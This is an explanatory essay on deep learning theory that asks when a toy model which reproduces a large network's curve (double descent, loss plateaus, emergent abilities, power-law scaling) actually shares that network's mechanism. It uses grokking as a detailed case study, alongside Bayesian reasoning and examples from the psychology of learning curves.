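# Reproducing a deep learning phenomenon versus sharing its mechanism

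## Toy models, large networks and the curves they share

Deep learning is the part of artificial intelligence that fits large neural networks to data. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and the networks behind current language models have billions or more. Nobody can work through the equations of such a network by hand, so researchers often study it using a toy model, a model simplified until they can solve it exactly or inspect every part.

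Much of this work concerns phenomena, which are repeatable patterns in how a network's error or ability changes with its size, data or training time. These patterns are usually plotted as curves, and small models often produce curves of the same shape as large ones. The resemblance may come from a common cause or from different causes, so matching curves alone are not enough to establish a shared mechanism.

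### How training works

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the fixed plan for the calculation, including the number of layers and the operation each layer performs. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers in that plan that training can change. The task supplies a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones.

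Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, usually by gradient descent. At each step, the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves all of them a small distance in the direction that lowers it. The new parameters are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the current parameters, ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Most training runs estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples because using all the data at every step would take too long.

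A training run starts from random parameter values and processes the examples in a random order. A random seed is the number that determines both. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds end with different parameters, and sometimes with visibly different curves, so researchers repeat a run with several seeds before they treat a pattern as real.

A network can reach a low loss on its training examples by memorising them. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, researchers test it on examples kept out of training. Its error on these examples is called the test error, and its loss on them is called the test loss.

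A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The network produces a raw score for every possible token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged over many tokens. If that probability was 0.67, the loss for the token is 0.41, and if it was 0.09, the loss is 2.41. Cross-entropy improves with every small gain in the correct token's probability, whereas accuracy, the share of answers that are right, improves only when the correct token becomes the most probable one.

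### Four curves

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, climbs to a peak and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where a model can just fit its training data exactly. Textbooks had covered the U-shaped part of the curve, to the left of the peak, and taught that a model that fits its training data perfectly will do badly on new data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named the full curve and found it in neural networks and in random forests, a method built from decision trees. One of their experiments used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a two-layer network whose first layer kept its random starting weights. With 10,000 features, just enough for an exact fit, the model could not classify new digits at all. With many more,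 it did better than the best of the smaller models. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace the pattern back to experiments by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, which varied the number of examples instead of the size of the model. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, perhaps because standard training methods already restrain overfitting.

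A loss plateau is a long stretch of a single network's training in which the loss, plotted against the number of training steps, stays almost flat before dropping quickly. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, produced a clear case with a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind language models. It received 16 numbers and had to add each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The loss hardly moved between steps 50 and 150, then suddenly fell to its best value. Reports of plateaus go back to the 1990s, and Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, credit a 1995 analysis by Saad and Solla with finding them in the equations of a two-layer network. Yoshida and Okada also overlaid 100 runs with different random starting weights. Small networks showed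 plateaus when they learned to classify iris flowers but no noticeable plateaus when they learned handwritten digits, so the data matter as well as the network.

The graph of an emergent ability plots each model as a single point, with scale (usually training computation) on the horizontal axis and the score on some task on the vertical axis. Small models score no better than guessing, while models past a certain scale score well above that. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' curve. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22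 arithmetic operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion parameters. Some of these jumps had appeared in earlier reports, including the GPT-3 paper of 2020; Wei and colleagues collected them and adapted the idea of emergence from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Researchers dispute whether the jumps are real, since some of them disappear when an all-or-nothing score is replaced with a smoother one, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

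Power-law scaling is the smoothest of the four curves. The horizontal axis is the number of parameters N (or the amount of data or computation), the vertical axis is the test loss L, and the points follow L = E + A/N^a. Here E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model becomes, because even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several plausible words comes next. A/N^a is the reducible loss, and a is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − a log N, so the graph is a straight line on logarithmic axes only if E is first subtracted from the loss; the total loss flattens out towards E. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted E = 2.20 and a = 0.13. By their formula, going from one million to 100 million parameters lowers the total loss only from 2.48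 to 2.36, about 5 per cent, while the reducible loss falls by 45 per cent. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving E out of the fit can make the exponent look less than half its true size. The earliest report of power-law scaling they cite is by Cortes and colleagues, from 1993. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, followed some trends in language models over more than seven orders of magnitude.

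### Reproduction and shared mechanism

The target network is the large or realistic network whose behaviour a researcher wants to explain. A reproduction occurs when a toy model shows a curve of the same shape as the target network's.

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied a well-known toy model, the deep linear network, which has several layers but omits the usual nonlinear functions between them. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, and it does poorly on complex real problems. Yet its loss during training shows long plateaus and sudden drops, and for suitable starting weights the equations for its learning have exact solutions. Saxe and colleagues compared these solutions with the learning curves of a nonlinear network on the same task and found reasonably close agreement, though they noted that the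 agreement probably depends on the problem.

Matching a curve's shape is a loose standard. Much of the theory before 2017 already predicted that error would fall as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured in real applications mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35. The older models correctly predicted a power law but got its steepness wrong, and a difference that large matters a great deal to anyone paying for data.

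Even if a toy model matched every number in a target network's curve, the two curves could still have different causes. A mechanism is the set of parts, quantities and interactions that cause the curve in a given system. The toy model and the target network share a mechanism when the same cause, at a stated level of detail, produces the curve in both.

A pendulum clock and a quartz clock can keep the same time all day through different mechanisms. In the pendulum clock, gravity and the length of the rod set the rate. In the quartz clock, a circuit counts the vibrations of a small crystal, whose rate depends on its shape and stiffness. Someone who thought the quartz clock worked like a pendulum would wrongly expect it to run slow on the Moon, as a pendulum clock would. At a coarser level of description, though, the two clocks do share a mechanism, because each is a steady oscillator with a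 counter attached.

Deep learning has many pairs of this kind. A common toy model is the linearised network, which replaces a network with a straight-line approximation around its starting parameters. Simon and colleagues note that it captures both double descent and scaling laws, although it lacks the strong feature learning of ordinary networks, whose internal representations of the data change during training. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (Berthier, Montanari and Zhou, 2023) lists three existing theories of plateaus and observes that they disagree about the basic mechanism. The power law also has competing explanations. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives it from a power law in the data, while Barkeshli and colleagues obtained one from data that contain no power law.

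Toy models are still useful. Physicists learned a great deal from the hydrogen atom and the ideal spring, and Simon and colleagues similarly value solvable networks for revealing mechanisms to look for in realistic ones. Suggesting a mechanism is a more modest role than explaining the phenomenon. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that one empirical phenomenon may admit several incompatible idealisations, and that a scaling law can summarise behaviour without a complete account of its cause. Researchers can at least look for the suggested mechanism, since they can record every weight and gradient of a network as it trains, and can change any of them. The remaining question is what else they must show, beyond the matching curve, before a toy model counts as an explanation of that curve in a large network.

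## Why a matching curve is weak evidence of a shared mechanism

A toy model that reproduces a large network's curve seems to support the idea that the two share a mechanism. For a curve C and a mechanism M, the argument runs as follows:

1. The toy model shows C.
2. In the toy model, M causes C.
3. The target network shows C.
4. So M causes C in the target network.

Researchers can often establish the premises with near certainty. They solve the toy model's equations, or remove M from it and check whether the curve disappears, and they measure the large network directly. The conclusion still does not follow, because the argument does not address other possible causes of C. It also needs the premise that the other mechanisms that might be at work in the target network would be unlikely to produce C.

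Doctors face the same problem with symptoms. Measles causes fever, but so do dozens of other infections, so a fever alone is weak evidence of measles. Small white spots inside the cheeks are much stronger evidence, because hardly any other illness causes them.

Many deep learning curves are more like the fever. Loss plateaus and power-law scaling, for example, each have several competing explanations.

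### Putting numbers on the match

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the missing premise matters:

P(M | C) = P(M) × P(C | M) / [P(M) × P(C | M) + P(not M) × P(C | not M)]

P(M) is the probability, before anyone looks at the curve, that M is the cause in the target network. P(C | M) is the probability of seeing C if M is the cause, and P(C | not M) is the probability of seeing C if something else is the cause.

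Suppose M starts with a probability of 0.2, and C has a probability of 0.9 under M and 0.8 under its rivals. Observing C raises the probability of M to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 0.22, a gain of about two percentage points. Even if M made the curve certain, the probability would rise only to 0.24, because the rivals produce the curve nearly as reliably.

The 0.8 is an average over the rivals, weighted by how plausible each one is. One rival might have a prior probability of 0.5 and produce C 95 per cent of the time, and another a prior of 0.2 and produce it 75 per cent of the time. That leaves 0.1 for unknown causes, and if these produce C only 15 per cent of the time, the average is 0.8. In any real case, the 15 per cent is a guess. A researcher who has never looked for rivals will tend to set the average too low and so think the match is stronger evidence than it is.

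Now suppose that M also requires an internal variable, such as the overall size of the weights, to grow at a certain rate during training. The researcher measures the weights of the target network and finds that growth. If this result has a probability of 0.8 under M and 0.1 under the rivals, the probability of M rises from 0.2 to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 0.67. The growth is a little less likely under M than the curve was, but it is much stronger evidence because the rivals rarely produce it.

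The toy model does contribute something to this calculation. Before anyone built it, researchers may have doubted that M could produce such a curve. If they had put P(C | M) at 0.3, seeing the curve in the target network would have lowered the probability of M to about 0.09. The toy model shows that M readily produces C, which raises the probability of M to 0.22.

### Building a model until the curve appears

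These figures apply only if the researcher chose the toy model without regard to the curve. In practice, researchers usually start with a curve they have seen in a large network. They try a simple model that does not show it, then change the data or the starting weights until it does.

Suppose a toy model unrelated to the real cause has a one in five chance of showing the curve anyway. If a researcher fixes a single design in advance and it shows the curve, the match is mildly surprising. If the researcher tries ten such designs, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one shows the curve is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. A published match was then likely even if none of the designs captured the real cause. Readers who see only the successful design cannot correct for this, because they do not know how many others failed.

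Jeffares and van der Schaar made this point with a deliberately absurd theory. They rounded the parameters of trained networks to whole numbers and counted the primes. The count tracked test performance through double descent and through grokking, a pattern where a network does well on new data only long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. They also offered an explanation, that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data favour prime-valued weights. They conclude that nobody can judge such a theory by how well it describes the data that prompted it, and that it has to predict something beyond that data.

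In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) say they looked for the fewest ingredients of a language model that could still produce a power law during training. They took the ingredients from real language models, which ruled out most of the designs that a freer search might have tried. But producing the power law was the condition for stopping the search, so the power law could not also serve as a test of the finished toy model.

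### The power law of practice

Psychologists spent decades studying a curve of this kind, which shows people getting faster at a task as they practise it, with large gains early on and smaller ones later. A power law, A + B × N^(−r), and an exponential, A + B × e^(−rN), can both describe the average response time after N trials. Here A is the person's best possible time, B is how much practice can improve on the starting time, and r is the learning rate. The two curves can look much alike on a graph, but they imply different things about learning. On an exponential curve, each trial makes the same fraction r of the remaining improvement, whereas on a power law that fraction is r/N, which shrinks with practice.

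In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments on tasks from motor skills to problem solving. After averaging over the participants in each experiment, they found that the power law fitted better than the exponential in all 15. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) recounts how psychologists began to call it a law and build theories around it. One such theory, Gordon Logan's instance theory, derives the power law from a race between stored memories, in which the fastest determines the response. Like a toy model, the theory had a mechanism that produced the right curve.

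The averaging turned out to matter. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* works out what happens when every learner follows an exponential curve but some learn faster than others. Let a learner with rate r make errors with probability e^(−rt) after studying for time t, and let the rates in the group follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that slow learners are common and very fast ones rare. The group's average error is then

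∫ e^(−r) × e^(−rt) dr = 1/(1 + t),

with the integral running over all rates from zero to infinity. This is exactly a power law, although no individual in the group follows one.

At t = 9 the average error is 0.1. A learner with the mean rate of 1 has an error of about 0.0001 by then, while a learner with a rate of 0.1 still has an error of 0.41. The slowest quarter of learners accounts for about 95 per cent of the remaining errors. The group's progress slows because its fast learners have little left to learn, although no individual's rate of learning has changed.

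The average curve does not reveal the mix of learners either, because different mixes can give similar averages. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average error is (1 − e^(−t))/t, which is 0.111 at t = 9 and 0.050 at t = 20, compared with 0.100 and 0.048 for the exponential distribution. If the rates follow a bell curve cut in half at zero, the average also approaches 1/t. In noise-free simulations, *Power laws of learning and forgetting* found that a power law fitted the average better than an exponential did once the group had more than a few learners. The same arithmetic applies to a single person whose score averages over easy and hard items, and it could apply to a language model, whose test loss is an average over many tokens.

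In *The power law repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort therefore fitted power and exponential curves separately to each participant and condition in 17 data sets, which included memory search, mental arithmetic, counting and motor learning. The exponential fitted better in most cases, and they proposed replacing the power law of practice with an exponential law.

In their analysis, the exponential might have done best because it was more flexible, since two formulas with the same number of adjustable parameters can differ in how many shapes they can take. All three researchers joined Evans for the 2018 study, which used a statistic that estimates how well each formula would predict new data. They also allowed for a slow start, which puts a power law at a disadvantage because it falls steeply at first. An exponential form did best in 15 of the 17 data sets, and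 in 11 of those it included a delay before fast learning began. A power law with a delay did best in the other two, both in mental arithmetic, and the standard power law did best in none.

The fitted curves also differed at their ends. For one participant learning a complex sequence of key presses, the exponential implied a typical time of 6.3 seconds on the first trial and 1.71 seconds after long practice. The power law implied 15.9 seconds and 0.11 seconds, and 0.11 seconds is too short for anyone to complete such a sequence.

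In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 individual curves from the brain-training website Lumosity, whose parent company employed Hardy. Each curve had 500 scores on one of four tasks. A single power law accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in the averages for every task. But most individuals improved along one curve, often dropped back briefly, and then started on another that eventually took them higher, which Donner and Hardy interpret as a change of strategy. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, a smooth curve was the best description for only 14 to 22 per cent of participants, depending on the task.

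Donner and Hardy fitted the separate pieces with power laws, but exponentials did nearly as well. After allowing for measurement noise, comparable power-law and exponential versions accounted for 90.57 and 90.43 per cent of the variance, so the data give little reason to prefer either formula for the pieces. The data are also scores in timed games, whereas the earlier dispute was about response times. The shape of individual learning therefore remains open. But smooth exponential learners and learners who change strategy in jumps can both produce a smooth average, so a smooth average was never good evidence for a theory in which one process gradually slows down.

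### What a good fit must rule out

In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) criticised the habit of supporting psychological theories by showing that they fit data. They argued that a reader also needs to know how flexible the theory is, how variable the data are, and whether other outcomes were likely in the first place.

A toy model can match a large network's curve without sharing its mechanism. If a toy model of power-law scaling has an adjustable exponent, it can match almost any power law, so a match shows only that someone adjusted the exponent. If a large network's exponent ranges from 0.2 to 0.4 across random seeds, an average of 0.3 can hardly exclude a theory that predicts 0.25. If a theory predicts only that loss falls during training, it had almost no chance of being wrong, because gradient descent is designed to reduce the loss.

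Roberts and Pashler recommend identifying the results a theory rules out, then checking whether the data clearly avoid those results and whether any of them was plausible beforehand. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, develops this into a comparison of the outcomes a theory allows with those that seemed plausible before the experiment. A good fit is persuasive if the theory might well have failed. Suppose that every exponent between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely. A false theory that allows anything from 0.05 to 0.95 would still pass 90 per cent of the time, while one that allows only 0.32 to 0.35 would pass 3 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues' theory is closer to the second, because it fixes the exponent at 1/3 under stated conditions.

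Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe objected in a 2002 reply, *Theory development should begin (but not end) with good empirical fits*, that a good fit is still the right place to start developing a theory. A bad fit can be informative. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured counted heavily against the older theories of power-law scaling, which had predicted much steeper curves. This supports using fits to discard theories, but several theories can survive the same comparison. Roberts and Pashler also write that there seem to be no examples of a theory that rested mainly on good fits and led to demonstrable progress. That historical claim is more vulnerable, because a single convincing example would refute it.

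### Describing a curve and explaining it

A theory could pass a demanding test of fit and still only describe the curve. Philosophers of science have examined this possibility using Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. Hodgkin and Huxley held the voltage across the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre at fixed levels and measured how easily sodium and potassium passed through the membrane. They fitted formulas to these measurements and combined the formulas into equations that accurately reproduced the pulse's shape and speed.

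Hodgkin and Huxley's formula for potassium includes a quantity n, between 0 and 1, raised to the fourth power. They based this on a physical picture in which four particles must all be in position before potassium can pass. But they warned that the equations' success was no evidence for this picture, and that equations of a different form might have worked as well.

Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, sides with Hodgkin and Huxley. He distinguishes models that summarise data from sketches that leave out crucial details. He also distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which describe something that could produce the phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which describe what does produce it. On his account, the equations became part of an adequate explanation only as later researchers discovered the molecular channels that let sodium and potassium through. The equations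 also contain laws of physics and chemistry from which one can derive features of the pulse. Craver defends Hodgkin and Huxley's modesty on this point as well, in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model of the action potential*. In these terms, a toy model that reproduces a large network's curve is a how-possibly explanation until someone finds its mechanism in that network.

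In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, Levy objects that Craver mistakes a deliberate choice for a gap. Levy argues that Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecules because they were explaining the whole cell's behaviour as the combined result of a great many small events, and that listing the individual molecules would not improve that explanation. This seems right about the level of detail, and it matters for networks with billions of weights, where nobody wants an explanation that mentions each one. But it gives less support to inferring a shared mechanism from a matching curve alone. Hodgkin and Huxley had measured the sodium and potassium flows separately before they calculated the pulse, so the main quantities in their equations were known to exist in the nerve. A toy model's internal variables have no such support until somebody measures them in the target network.

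David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned the demand into a rule in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the mathematical relations between them must correspond to causal relations between those parts. The rule allows simplification, and not every variable needs a counterpart. Franklin-Hall (2016) writes more generally in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that philosophers of this school want a largely truthful representation of the system responsible for the phenomenon.

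Kaplan and Craver give the example of a model of finger movements. People can wag their two index fingers in opposite phase at low speed, but as they go faster, the fingers suddenly switch to moving in phase. An equation for the phase difference between the fingers captures this switch very well. None of its terms corresponds to a muscle, nerve or brain region, so Kaplan and Craver conclude that it describes the switch without explaining it.

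Daniel Weiskopf disagrees with the rule in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*. He discusses psychological models of how people recognise objects and sort things into categories. These models describe capacities and the processes behind them, and their parts need not match the parts of the brain. Weiskopf argues that they can still meet mechanists' standards for a good explanation, including the requirement to distinguish how things might work from how they do.

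If Weiskopf is right, a toy model might explain a large network's behaviour without matching it part by part. Researchers would still need evidence, other than the original curve, that the process the model describes takes place in the large network. A match can also be too detailed to be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that the full record of a network's weights, activations and gradients already predicts any curve the network produces, but teaches no general principle. How much detail two systems must share is a separate question from whether they share a cause.

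### Three claims about one toy model

Liu and colleagues separate these issues more clearly than most. They state three claims about their toy model, each with a different kind of evidence: that it resembles part of a language model, that it shows power-law training, and that the mechanism behind its power law is relevant to language models or dominates in them.

The toy model resembles the last stage of a language model by design. Both consist of a single layer of weights followed by a softmax, and in a language model that layer's input is the output of the earlier layers. The toy model learns to copy the output probabilities of a second, fixed network of the same form. But in the main experiments it had only 128 possible outputs, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens. Its inputs were also random numbers drawn from the same distribution throughout, while in a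 language model the earlier layers keep learning, which changes what the last layer receives.

Running the toy model was enough to check the claim about the curve. The loss followed a power law when the probabilities to be learned were sharply peaked, with most of the weight on a few outputs. When they were nearly even, the loss fell much faster, roughly exponentially. Besides looking at the shape of a language model's loss curve, researchers can therefore check whether its next-token probabilities are peaked enough for a power law.

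Only the claim about language models themselves concerns a shared mechanism, and Liu and colleagues say that establishing it requires a detailed analysis of the toy model and tests of the resulting predictions on real language models. Their phrase "relevant to, or dominates in" covers two different possibilities, because several mechanisms can operate in one network at once and one can be relevant without dominating. Suppose that one mechanism contributes a loss of 1/t and another a loss of 1/t^(1/3), with t measured in training steps. They contribute equally at the first step, but by step 1,000 their contributions are 0.001 and 0.1, so the faster-falling one accounts for only about 1 per cent of the loss. An experimenter could correctly identify that mechanism in the network and still be wrong to say that it explains the curve.

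Liu and colleagues' results show why reproducing a curve should be distinguished from sharing its mechanism. In the equations they solved, the exponent of 1/3 comes from steady growth in the size of the weights. But with weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking the weights, the toy model sometimes followed the same 1/3 curve with almost no such growth.

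## Tests that tell candidate mechanisms apart

A discriminating test is an observation or experiment for which candidate mechanisms predict different results, such as switching on weight decay in that toy model. Researchers can remove the supposed cause, vary it by degrees, measure the internal variable it requires, check several predictions with the same constants, or test their analysis on simulated curves with a known cause, though each of these methods can mislead.

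Grokking is a good case for comparing them, because several groups have proposed mechanisms for it and then tested one another's proposals.

### Grokking and four candidate mechanisms

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in networks learning small arithmetic tasks. In a typical task, the network receives two whole numbers smaller than a prime p and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 113 there are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network might train on 40 per cent of them. It soon gets every training pair right but does no better than guessing on the rest. Its accuracy on those remaining pairs later climbs to nearly 100 per cent, often after thousands more steps.

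In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Networks with a large norm can fit the training data in many ways that fail on new data, while solutions that generalise cluster around a moderate norm, w_c. If the norm starts too high, training quickly finds a memorised solution nearby. The training loss is then almost zero, so only weight decay still moves the weights much. With weight decay of strength γ, a norm that starts at w_0 shrinks as w_0 × e^(−γt) and reaches w_c after time ln(w_0/w_c)/γ. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay.

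In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the network first goes through lazy training, in which the weights move so little that it behaves much like its linearised version and its internal features hardly change. Lazy training can fit the training data even with features that suit the task badly. In the later, rich phase, the features change and the network generalises. Kumar and colleagues control laziness by multiplying the network's output by a number α. When α is large, a tiny movement of the weights changes the output enough to fit the data, so the features stay nearly fixed.

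A third explanation concerns circuits, which are groups of weights that together carry out a calculation. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer did modular addition after grokking. The transformer represented each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and combined the angles with a trigonometric identity. Because angles repeat after a full turn, combining them gives the remainder. Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed that such a circuit competes with one that memorises. The memorising circuit is stronger early on, but the generalising circuit can reach the same loss with a smaller weight norm, so weight decay gradually favours it.

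In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) attribute the delay in grokking to the softmax. Once a network has every training answer right, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by scaling up all its scores. Doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87 and cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 without changing the answer. They argue that this growth takes up most of each update and so delays more useful changes.

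Eventually the network can stop learning. Softmax adds up the exponentials of the scores, and computers usually store each number with about seven significant digits. When the correct answer's score is about 17 higher than another, rounding removes the smaller exponential from the sum. If this happens to every other score, the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1, the loss is exactly zero, and the correct answer's score receives no gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

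### Removing the supposed cause

To learn about the target network, researchers have to remove the mechanism from that network, not just from the toy model. If the curve still appears, the mechanism was not necessary there. It probably was necessary if the curve disappears and the removal did not disturb anything else.

Kumar and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on addition modulo 23. They trained it on 90 per cent of the pairs, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network still grokked, and its weight norm rose as it did. Grokking in general therefore does not require a falling weight norm, or weight decay that favours an efficient circuit. Softmax collapse is not necessary for a delay either, because squared error involves no softmax.

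This is a counterexample to any claim about all grokking, but it doesn't rule out narrower claims. Varma and colleagues' proposal concerns networks trained with cross-entropy and weight decay, where weight decay could still be decisive.

Prieto and colleagues removed rounding errors from networks with two hidden layers and no weight decay. With fairly large training sets, these networks began to generalise, then stopped when softmax collapse began. Calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers, which can handle a gap of about 37 between scores, delayed the collapse and raised test accuracy, while using 16-bit numbers made the collapse happen sooner. Changing the precision is a clean intervention because the data, starting weights and loss formula all stay the same.

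Extra precision was not enough when networks trained on only 40 per cent of the pairs. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. Networks that had stayed at chance level then grokked without weight decay, even though their weight norms rose substantially. This is a less clean test than adding precision, because it changes the gradients even where no rounding error would have occurred. But the reverse experiment supports the same explanation. When they cut off the gradients for the correct answers in a network that was already generalising, its progress stopped.

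These results explain why some networks never generalise without weight decay. They do not explain why others generalise late. To test their account of the delay, Prieto and colleagues removed the growth of the scores itself. In many networks, multiplying every weight by the same number greater than 1 enlarges all the scores, so they built an optimiser that discards the part of the gradient pointing along the current weights:

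∇L(θ) − [θ·∇L(θ) / θ·θ] θ

A one-layer transformer trained this way on subtraction with p = 113 reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting.

Showing that a cause is necessary does not show that it is sufficient. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports experiments that tested for each in grokking. Restricting weight updates to a few directions the weights had followed in an ordinary run prevented grokking, so movement outside those directions was necessary. Increasing the curvature of the loss, another proposed cause, had no effect, so curvature was not sufficient.

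### Varying the cause by degrees

A prediction of an effect's size can be wrong in many more ways than a prediction of whether the effect will disappear when its proposed cause is removed. *Omnigrok* predicts that the delay before a network generalises is inversely proportional to weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark found that this held across a roughly hundredfold range of weight decay in a transformer learning modular addition. In a network learning handwritten digits, it held only for weight decay between about 0.1 and 1.0. Below that range, the network generalised sooner than predicted.

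The agreement is impressive, but the weight norm is not the only possible explanation for it. Kumar and colleagues point out that weight decay also changes a network's features at a rate proportional to the decay strength, so their account predicts the same relation.

Another *Omnigrok* experiment has a similar problem. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark started a transformer at 0.8 times its usual weight norm and rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm at that value. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. This result is consistent with three of the four candidate mechanisms. The weight-norm account predicts it, but smaller weights also make a network less lazy, and a fixed norm limits the growth that Prieto and colleagues blame for the delay.

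Kumar and colleagues separated two of the candidate mechanisms by reducing only α and leaving the initial weight norm alone. The delay shrank until it vanished, both on handwritten digits and in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. A smaller initial norm is therefore not the only way to remove the delay.

The most detailed experiment of this kind is in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small network on addition with p = 59. In ordinary runs, it generalised when its weight norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the training with a clamp. Once the network had memorised the training pairs, the clamp rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. They ran each setting with 16 random seeds.

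With the norm held at 0.85 times 54.6, the median run generalised after 1,492 steps. The median rose to 4,077 steps at a multiple of 1.00, 13,426 at 1.15 and 27,925 at 1.30. Over most of this range the delay grew exponentially, roughly doubling with each 0.1 added to the multiple. The network generalised at whichever norm the clamp imposed, so it did not have to reach a particular one. This revises the *Omnigrok* account, because within the tested range the norm controlled how long generalisation took but did not determine whether it happened.

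Clamping the norm at 1.00 took about as long as ordinary training, so the rescaling itself did not cause the delay. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely altered the time by only about 15 per cent. An eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, while raising the norm by about half lengthened it 19-fold.

The same experiment shows that a yes-or-no test can give the wrong answer if training stops too early. At 1.30, no run had generalised after 20,000 steps. Truong and colleagues had earlier stopped at that point and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. By 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 runs had generalised.

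The effect also depends on whether the network has layer normalisation, as many transformers do. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, which cancels much of the effect of the weights' size. In a transformer with layer normalisation, clamping one group of weights at a time at most doubled the delay. Without layer normalisation, the exponential relation returned.

### Measuring the internal variable

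Recording an internal variable does not interfere with training. The drawback is that two changes can happen together without either causing the other.

Before they used the clamp, Truong and colleagues measured the norm at the moment of generalisation. It stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of pairs used for training rose from 30 to 65 per cent. In another set of runs, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time to generalise sevenfold, but the norm stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. The clamp showed that weight decay had simply brought the norm to these values by the time the network generalised, although values this steady look like a threshold that the network must cross.

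Kumar and colleagues' measurements also showed a limit of the lazy-to-rich account. They split the test error of their toy model, which learns a quadratic function, into parts. The error rose early because the network fitted linear patterns, and fell later because its weights aligned with the right direction. They then compared the transformer's loss with that of its linearised version. The two losses soon diverged, yet the transformer still grokked later. They conclude that the transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

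The toy model correctly identified α as a setting that controls the delay in that transformer, but its explanation of why α works did not fully carry over. Changing α may also change the size of the scores that enter the softmax, and so act partly through the mechanism that Prieto and colleagues describe.

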